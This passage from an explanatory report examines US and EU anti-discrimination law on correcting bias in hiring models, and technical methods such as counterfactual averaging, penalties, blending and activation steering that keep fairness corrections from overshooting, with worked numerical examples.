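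The fullest statement of the new position is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The office would also make claims harder to win. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and offer evidence of an equally effective alternative with less impact.

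The opinion is not a court ruling, and Congress has not repealed disparate impact. According to the National Law Review, private claimants and state agencies can still enforce it under Title VII. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines in July 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* quotes their purpose of protecting employers that made race- or sex-conscious decisions to improve opportunities for minorities and women. Another firm, Seyfarth, reported in summer 2026 that the agency's chair expected to address the guidelines on employment tests in a later proposal.

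If courts accept the office's reading, employers will have less legal reason to correct their models and will face more legal risk if they do. The *Ricci* defence requires an employer to show that the uncorrected practice would probably have been unlawful. Under the office's reading, almost any rational practice would be lawful, so the defence would rarely apply.

State laws can still prohibit discriminatory effects. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which lawmakers postponed before it took effect, excluded from its definition of algorithmic discrimination the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. That exemption concerned who gets into the pool and did not clearly cover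 changing applicants' scores. Even a clear state exemption could not permit what Title VII forbids.

### Using the attribute only in training

A developer can use the protected attribute to correct past data and then train a model without using that attribute as an input. In the hiring example, the employer could subtract the recruiters' four-point bonus from men's past scores and predict from experience alone. The resulting formula, 50 + 2 × Experience, gives a man and a woman with the same experience the same score, though men still score six points higher on average.

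Ho and Xiang say that this approach has more legal appeal because it looks more neutral, but they doubt that it is always safe or fair. They imagine a technology company that counts applicants' elective computer science courses. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated in class, so the count is a weaker measure of their ability. A model without access to group membership gives the count the same weight for everyone and misses some strong minority candidates. A court that requires any use of race to be as limited and effective as possible might object to this inefficiency.

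The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are members of the group whose share falls. On this view, a developer who reweighted training data to raise one group's selection rate could be liable even though the model never saw anyone's race. The Office cites, among other authorities, Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case, which is not binding law.

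That argument is hard to reconcile with the freedom *Ricci* left employers to design fair tests. An employer that removes a documented error from its training data probably has a better defence than one that adjusts the data until the hiring rates look right. But if the correction overshoots, the first employer may find it harder to show that it was only removing an error.

### Correcting documented discrimination

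Ho and Xiang propose a legal basis for corrections that read the protected attribute. They draw on cases about government contracts, in which courts have allowed some explicit preferences for minority-owned firms. Governments had to show that they had contributed to the disparity, and they had to limit the remedy to what the evidence supported. A common form of evidence is a study that compares minority-owned firms' share of contracts with their share of qualified firms.

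Ho and Xiang's example is the University of Michigan, which once gave underrepresented minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck this down in 2003 as too mechanical. Ho and Xiang suggest that, under the contracting cases, the university could have asked how much its own past practices had harmed those applicants. If its preferences for alumni's children had put them at a 20-point disadvantage on average, that could have justified a 20-point correction.

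This approach sets a different target from the total effect. In the hiring example, the employer could remove the four points that came from its own recruiters, but not the six that came through experience if it had no part in those. A method that brought the total effect to zero would then over-correct by six points.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar view by asking when a decision-maker first perceives someone's sex or race. An employer reading an application cannot change the applicant's past experience, so it is responsible only for what happens after that. If its interviewers then mark women down, the lower scores are part of the employer's effect on those women. Rahmattalabi and Xiang warn that an employer that tries to make up for discrimination by society in general risks reverse discrimination lawsuits.

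Ho and Xiang anticipate the objection that their approach over-corrects, and reply that it does the opposite because it covers only bias that an organisation can measure and trace to itself. They give more weight to the complaint that it protects minorities too little. For example, an agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's data may reproduce the company's bias without being able to show that the agency itself was responsible.

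Their argument has weakened since 2023. They had warned that a shift towards banning all racial classification could undermine it, and the Harvard decision moved in that direction. The law firm Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Race-Conscious Admissions Programs* says the majority was sceptical even of using an institution's own past discrimination to justify considering race today. Anderson thinks the decision leaves that justification available, because earlier precedent recognises it and neither university relied on it, but she finds it unclear whether it would succeed. The executive branch is more hostile. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that, in the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the guidelines encouraging voluntary race-conscious hiring preferences violate equal protection.

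In practice, an employer would also have to document its own discrimination, and the victims could use that evidence against it.

Ho and Xiang's proposal is still the most promising defence of a correction that uses race or sex, but it does not cover an overshoot, which by definition exceeds the documented harm. They note that employers' voluntary affirmative action plans must not "unnecessarily trammel" other people's rights. The size of a correction matters directly under that standard, and a man disadvantaged by an overshoot could argue that every point beyond the documented harm was unnecessary.

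### Positive action in the European Union

EU law permits some preferences under the name of positive action. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give specific advantages to the underrepresented sex at work. Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice set limits on them:

- *Kalanke* (1995) concerned a law in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. The judges rejected it because the priority was absolute and unconditional.
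- *Marschall* (1997) upheld a similar rule in another German state, because it allowed an exception when reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. Employers had to assess every candidate individually and objectively.
- *Abrahamsson* (2000) rejected a Swedish rule under which a university could appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

An offset that a model applies to every man, with no individual review, resembles the rule in *Kalanke*. If the model over-corrects, it may also put a less qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man, as in *Abrahamsson*. But the comparison depends on what the scores mean. If four points of a man's score come from favouritism, removing them shows more accurately who is better qualified, and only a further deduction would give the woman preference. These judgments did not address statistical corrections,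 so they leave open whether judges would accept this distinction.

If a model uses sex only in training, a man would more likely allege indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify under a proportionality test. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues explain that the employer must have a legitimate and sufficiently important aim, and its method must be necessary and do no more harm than the aim requires. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify.

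The size of a correction matters more under this test than in an American disparate-treatment case. Reducing bias against women is a legitimate aim. But if the employer could have used an equally practical method that left no gap, it would struggle to show that putting men three points behind was necessary.

### What a negative effect would prove

A negative prediction effect is not in itself a violation under either system, because it may change few decisions. Suppose a correction leads an employer to interview 500 of 1,000 women and 470 of 1,000 similar men. The men's rate is 94% of the women's, well above the 80% that American agencies use as a rule of thumb, which here would be 400 men. Whatever the group rates, an individual man could still claim disparate treatment if the model used his sex as an input.

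The effect could still be useful evidence. Claimants in American disparate-impact cases must identify the practice that caused a disparity, and comparing the model with and without its correction could help them do so. The employer could reply that the claimant's causal graph is wrong, or that the total effect includes differences in experience that the employer was not responsible for.

None of the judgments discussed here concerned a causal fairness method, so they do not establish which causal graph a court should accept, who must prove that it is correct, or whether an employer that knew its method overshot would be in a worse legal position than one that did not.

 

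A court could not decide a case from a causal graph alone either. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, the graphs for affirmative action and reverse discrimination have the same arrows, so the court would need evidence about the particular employer to tell the two apart.

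## How can over-correction be prevented?

Subtracting an estimated effect may remove too much. A developer can reduce that risk by replacing the subtraction with an average, by limiting how far the remaining effect can be from zero in either direction, or by tuning the strength of the correction. Each method depends on assumptions that can fail. An employer will find an over-correction hard to defend if a practical alternative would have avoided it.

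### Averaging a person's two predictions

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, start with an ordinary model f that uses every feature, including A. For each person, they estimate what the features would have been with the other value of A. They run the model on both versions and weight each prediction by the share of the population with that value of A:

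Ŷ = p₀ × f(x₀, 0) + p₁ × f(x₁, 1)

Here x₀ and x₁ are the person's features with A = 0 and A = 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the population shares.

In the hiring example, an ordinary model predicts 50 + 2 × Experience + 4A. A woman with six years of experience gets 62. As a man, she would have had nine years and a prediction of 72. If half the applicants are men, her averaged prediction is 67. A man with nine years also gets 67, because his two predictions are also 72 and 62.

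If the counterfactuals are correct, this method makes every individual effect zero, however biased f is, so it cannot over-correct. A woman's record gives x₀, and the causal model computes x₁ from it. Had she been a man, her record would have given x₁, and the causal model would have computed x₀. The formula uses the same two sets of features in both cases, so it returns the same prediction.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the protected attribute, A, is independent of the background causes. They also assume that, for a given value of A, each set of features corresponds to only one set of background causes. Without the second assumption, changing the sex in a record from woman to man and back might not restore the original record.

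Each weight must be tied to a value of A, regardless of which version of the person is real. If a developer instead gives 30% of the weight to each person's real version and 70% to the counterfactual one, the woman gets 0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 72 = 69 and the man gets 65, which is an over-correction of four points.

With population shares as weights, and the best possible f, no other counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate. Fairness still has a cost, which Zhou and colleagues calculate for squared error as

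p₀ × p₁ × (average squared effect of A on the outcome)

In the hiring example, this is 0.25 × 10² = 25, because every prediction moves five points. Doubling the effect would quadruple it. This calculation measures error against the recorded scores, which include the men's advantage.

Errors in estimated counterfactuals can bring the effect back. If the employer believes that being male adds 3 + e years of experience instead of three, the woman's counterfactual prediction rises by 2e and the man's falls by 2e. Her average becomes 67 + e and his becomes 67 − e, so the prediction effect is −2e. Overestimating men's lead by half a year therefore over-corrects by one point, and underestimating it by half a year under-corrects by one point.

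Zhou and colleagues prove that if the estimated features are always within ε of the true ones, and the model's prediction changes by at most L per unit change in the features, the remaining effect is at most L × ε. In the example, L is two points per year and ε is half a year, so the limit is one point, which is exactly the error that occurred. The limit applies only to the size of the effect, not its direction.

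Their experiments compared averaging the predictions with two older methods. One uses only the inferred background causes, and the other, which *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes, combines the features of the two versions before predicting. With true counterfactuals, all three methods removed the effect completely, and averaging was the most accurate. When the researchers added random errors to the counterfactuals, averaging was the fairest. When they added the same small shift to every counterfactual, the older methods were fairer until the random errors grew. Averaging is therefore vulnerable to the error that matters most here, because a constant shift can over-correct for everyone at once.

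Zhou and colleagues also simulated law school records so that they knew the true counterfactuals, which the methods had to estimate. Averaging did best when f was trained on both real and estimated counterfactual records, and was then fairer and more accurate than the older methods. All these tests used the absolute values of effects, so they do not show how often averaging overshot.

### Limits on both sides of zero

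A developer can also build the correction into training by adding a penalty for unfairness to the model's loss. Whether the model can overshoot depends on the form of the penalty. Let b be the base effect and r the effect that the model leaves, and suppose that the loss of accuracy is (r − b)². With a weight λ on the penalty, training could minimise either of these:

squared penalty: (1 − λ)(r − b)² + λr²

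signed penalty: (1 − λ)(r − b)² + λr

Setting each derivative to zero gives

squared penalty: r = (1 − λ)b

signed penalty: r = b − λ / (2(1 − λ))

The squared penalty shrinks the effect towards zero but never past it. The signed penalty keeps decreasing as the effect falls below zero, so it can reverse the effect. Under the signed penalty, a base effect of ten points becomes +0.5 at λ = 0.95, −2 at λ = 0.96 and −14.5 at λ = 0.98. For a given λ, the signed penalty also subtracts the same amount from every base effect, so it reverses small effects first, unlike FairPFN.

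*Fair Inference On Outcomes*, by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, sets limits instead of a penalty. Their method looks for the best-fitting model whose effect along the unfair paths lies between a lower and an upper limit. An upper limit of +2 alone would allow an effect of −14.5, but adding a lower limit of −2 rules it out.

The best-fitting model will usually have an effect at the limit nearest the base effect, here +2, because reducing the effect further lowers accuracy. This leaves a margin against over-correction but none against under-correction. If the effect on new applicants differs from the estimate by a random error with a standard deviation of one point, it will be negative in about 2% of cases and above +2 in half of them. A developer who wants a margin against both can train with tighter limits and keep ±2 for the final test.

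The limits apply to an estimated effect, and that estimate depends on the causal graph. If the employer mistakes three points of confounding for an effect of sex, a model with an estimated effect of +2 has a true effect of −1.

Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, combine a two-sided penalty with a one-sided one to remove the direct effect of the protected attribute A. During training, they repeatedly fit a small regression of the model's predictions on A and on each person's probability of having A = 1, given their other features. The two-sided penalty is squared and pulls the coefficients for A towards zero from either side. The one-sided penalty limits how closely the predictions follow the probability, which stops other features from standing in for A. It applies only when the coefficient on the probability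 is larger in size than a target taken from the data. If that coefficient fell too low, or changed sign while staying smaller in size than the target, this penalty would not apply, and only the accuracy part of the loss would counteract the change.

On the Adult data, the coefficients for A approached zero as the researchers strengthened the penalty. For XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, the gap between men and women in favourable predictions fell from 10 to 6 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 85% to 83%. Performance fell more on credit data from Experian, the researchers' employer, with age as the protected attribute. The gap fell from 28 points to 9, while precision, the share of approved customers who did not default, fell from 96% to 89%. These gaps are absolute and include indirect effects that the method is designed to leave in place.

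### Averaging over the protected attribute alone

For developers who want to remove only the direct effect, Grabowicz and colleagues propose the marginal interventional mixture. They train a full model that includes A, then average its predictions over the population distribution of A while keeping each person's other features as they are:

Ŷ(x) = p₀ × f(x, 0) + p₁ × f(x, 1)

With equal numbers of men and women, the hiring model becomes 52 + 2 × Experience. Sex is no longer an input, so the model has no offset for sex that could overshoot, and two people with the same record get the same score. A year of experience still adds two points, whereas deleting the column for sex raised this to three. The prediction effect is +6, compared with +9 after deletion. All six points come through experience, and the mixture under-corrects if the target is a total effect of zero.

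Grabowicz and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations. As they increased the correlation between A and another feature, a model trained without A relied more and more on that feature, while the mixture's reliance on it stayed the same. On COMPAS, German and Adult, the mixture removed A's direct influence and kept the influence of the two features most correlated with A. Most competing methods left smaller gaps between groups, but they used A directly or changed the influence of those features, and they were often less accurate.

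In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) gave the two values of A equal weight and tested the method on the same three datasets with three types of model. The gap in favourable predictions fell by at most 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. They prove that the gap disappears under certain assumptions, but it would not disappear in the hiring example, because men have more experience.

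The full model can separate the effect of A from the effects of the other features only if both groups include people with similar features. If nearly every man has more experience than nearly every woman, it is hard to tell from the data how much of the gap comes from sex itself. The model might then add 11.5 points for men and subtract half a point for each year of experience, which still leaves men ten points ahead. After averaging, only the weight on experience would remain, putting men 1.5 points behind.

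If a mediator is itself unfair, Grabowicz and colleagues correct it before they correct the prediction. They infer the part of the person's experience that sex does not explain, replace the person's own A with its population mean, and recalculate:

corrected experience = experience − 3 × (A − 0.5)

The woman with six years and the man with nine both get 7.5 years, so the formula 52 + 2 × Experience gives both 67. Averaging their real and counterfactual predictions gives the same result, and this method has the same weakness. If the employer uses 3.5 instead of three in the correction, the man gets 66.5 and the woman 67.5.

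### Adjusting the strength

Some methods have a setting for the strength of the correction. A developer can add one to any other method by blending its predictions with those of an uncorrected model:

blend = s × corrected prediction + (1 − s) × uncorrected prediction

The effects blend in the same proportions as the predictions, so if the corrected model overshoots, some value of s below 1 brings the average effect to zero. This also works for FairPFN, which has no strength setting of its own. Zhou and colleagues blended several fair predictors with an uncorrected one to trade fairness against accuracy, not to fix an overshoot.

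To choose s, a developer can follow four steps:

1. Set aside data that neither model has trained on.
2. At each of several strengths, measure accuracy and the signed prediction effect, with an interval.
3. Among the strengths whose intervals lie inside the tolerance band, choose the most accurate.
4. Measure the chosen blend again on a fresh sample, because the best of many candidates may have won by luck.

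### Activation steering

One experiment shows how much the right correction strength can vary. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* corrects a trained TabPFN model without retraining it. Each of the model's 12 layers represents a person's record as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the model on real records and on copies with the race changed. They used the difference between the two sets of activations in the eleventh layer as a direction that represents race. During prediction, they added α times this direction to the activations, so α = 0 means no correction.

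They created the altered records in two ways. One changed only race. In the other, a small language model also changed any features it classified as affected by race. The researchers learned directions from COMPAS and from the records of children assessed for urinary tract infections (UTIs), then tested each direction on both datasets. The table shows the results, in percentage points, of raising α from 0 to 75. The effect is the average size of the change in a person's prediction when race changes.

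| Direction learned from | Altered records | Tested on | Change in effect | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTI | Race only | UTI | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| UTI | Race only | COMPAS | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS | Race only | UTI | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| COMPAS | Race only | COMPAS | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| UTI | Language model | UTI | −2.1 | 0 |
| UTI | Language model | COMPAS | −1.8 | −2.0 |
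| COMPAS | Language model | UTI | −8.8 | 0 |
| COMPAS | Language model | COMPAS | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

The absolute effect fell in seven of the eight tests. In the other, it fell modestly until α reached about 40 and then rose. This pattern could be a sign of over-correction, but a simple overshoot does not fit the numbers. If the effect had fallen in a straight line and reached zero at α = 40, it would have been −0.875 times its original size at α = 75, still smaller in magnitude than at the start. Instead, it ended 16.5 points above its starting value. The researchers suspect that the cause was changing race while leaving closely correlated features unchanged. Without signed effects, nobody can tell whether predictions reversed in any of the eight tests.

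The researchers used a correction strength of α = 75 for every comparison and acknowledge that some settings may need a different value. A developer who had checked COMPAS separately would have stopped at about 40. The correction mainly reduced the direct effect of race, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several tests.

### Allowing for noisy estimates

A developer with little data can shrink an estimated effect towards the average before subtracting it. Suppose men's advantage averages four points across an employer's departments, with a standard deviation of two. In one department the estimate is ten points, with a standard error of two. The shrinkage factor is 2² / (2² + 2²) = 0.5, so the best guess is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. The employer therefore subtracts seven points instead of ten. This assumes that the department resembles the others. If its recruiters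 do favour men by ten points, women stay three points behind.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much unfairness can remain when the sample is limited. Its method adjusts the scores of an existing model. It sorts people into narrow bands of ability and ranks each person against members of the same group in the same band. Each person then gets the weighted average of the groups' scores at that rank. For example, a woman who ranks above 80% of the women in her band gets the weighted average of the 80th-percentile scores for women and men in that band. With unlimited data and narrow enough bands, the two groups' scores would match at every level of ability.

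The researchers prove that, with n people, the remaining unfairness is very likely to be below a limit proportional to (log n / n)^(1/3). Their measure squares the distance between the groups' scores. Ignoring the logarithm, the limit on the distance itself is therefore proportional to n^(-1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many people, though the actual gap may be much smaller than the limit. Narrower bands make comparisons between people fairer but contain fewer people, so the researchers warn against using too many bands when the sample is small or one group is much smaller than the other.

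They also provide rules for keeping unfairness within a chosen limit, which has to allow for estimation error as well as any effect left in on purpose. Their measure of unfairness does not show which group is ahead. The method assumes that the measure of ability is correct. If that measure overrates women, they will end up ahead of equally able men.

### Retraining a PFN, or declining to correct

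Retraining FairPFN on synthetic data with more strong effects would help show whether its original training data cause it to overshoot. If so, the retraining would also be a remedy. The new data would still need many weak effects, because a network trained mostly on strong ones will tend to overestimate weak effects when the evidence is unclear, and so over-correct them. Robertson and colleagues did not test this remedy.

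Another untested idea is for the software to decline to correct small datasets, where FairPFN made its worst errors. It could rerun the model on random resamples of the user's data and decline if the prediction effect varied too much.

Declining to correct leaves the whole base effect in place. If a correction has random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the remaining effect has an average size of about 0.8σ. For 250 rows, σ is roughly 0.06, so the average size is about 0.05. If under-correction and over-correction count equally, declining is better only when the base effect is smaller than that. FairPFN over-corrected mainly when the base effect was large, so declining would rarely be the right response in those cases. Blending its predictions with those of an uncorrected model would usually leave a smaller effect than declining.

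### A worked example

Suppose the employer used a small early sample and estimated men's advantage at 12 points instead of 10. Its corrected model adds six points to every woman's predicted score and subtracts six from every man's, which leaves men two points behind. The employer blends this model with the uncorrected one and tests several strengths of correction on new applicants, where the standard error of the effect is 0.3. It accepts a strength only if the 90% interval for the effect lies between −1 and +1.

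The table gives each blend's typical error (root mean squared error), assuming ability has a standard deviation of five points. The fair scores in the last column split men's ten-point advantage equally between the groups.

| Strength | Prediction effect | 90% interval | Error against recorded scores | Error against fair scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | +9.5 to +10.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | +4.0 | +3.5 to +4.5 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
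| 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.1 to +0.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −1.3 to −0.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Only a correction strength of 0.8 passes. At 0.9 the estimate is inside the band, but the interval extends beyond −1. Reducing the strength from 1 to 0.8 also lowers the error against recorded scores from 7.8 points to 6.9. An employer that chose the strength by that error alone would make no correction, because the recorded scores include the men's advantage. A real employer could not calculate the last column, so it has to choose the acceptable effect first and compare accuracy afterwards.
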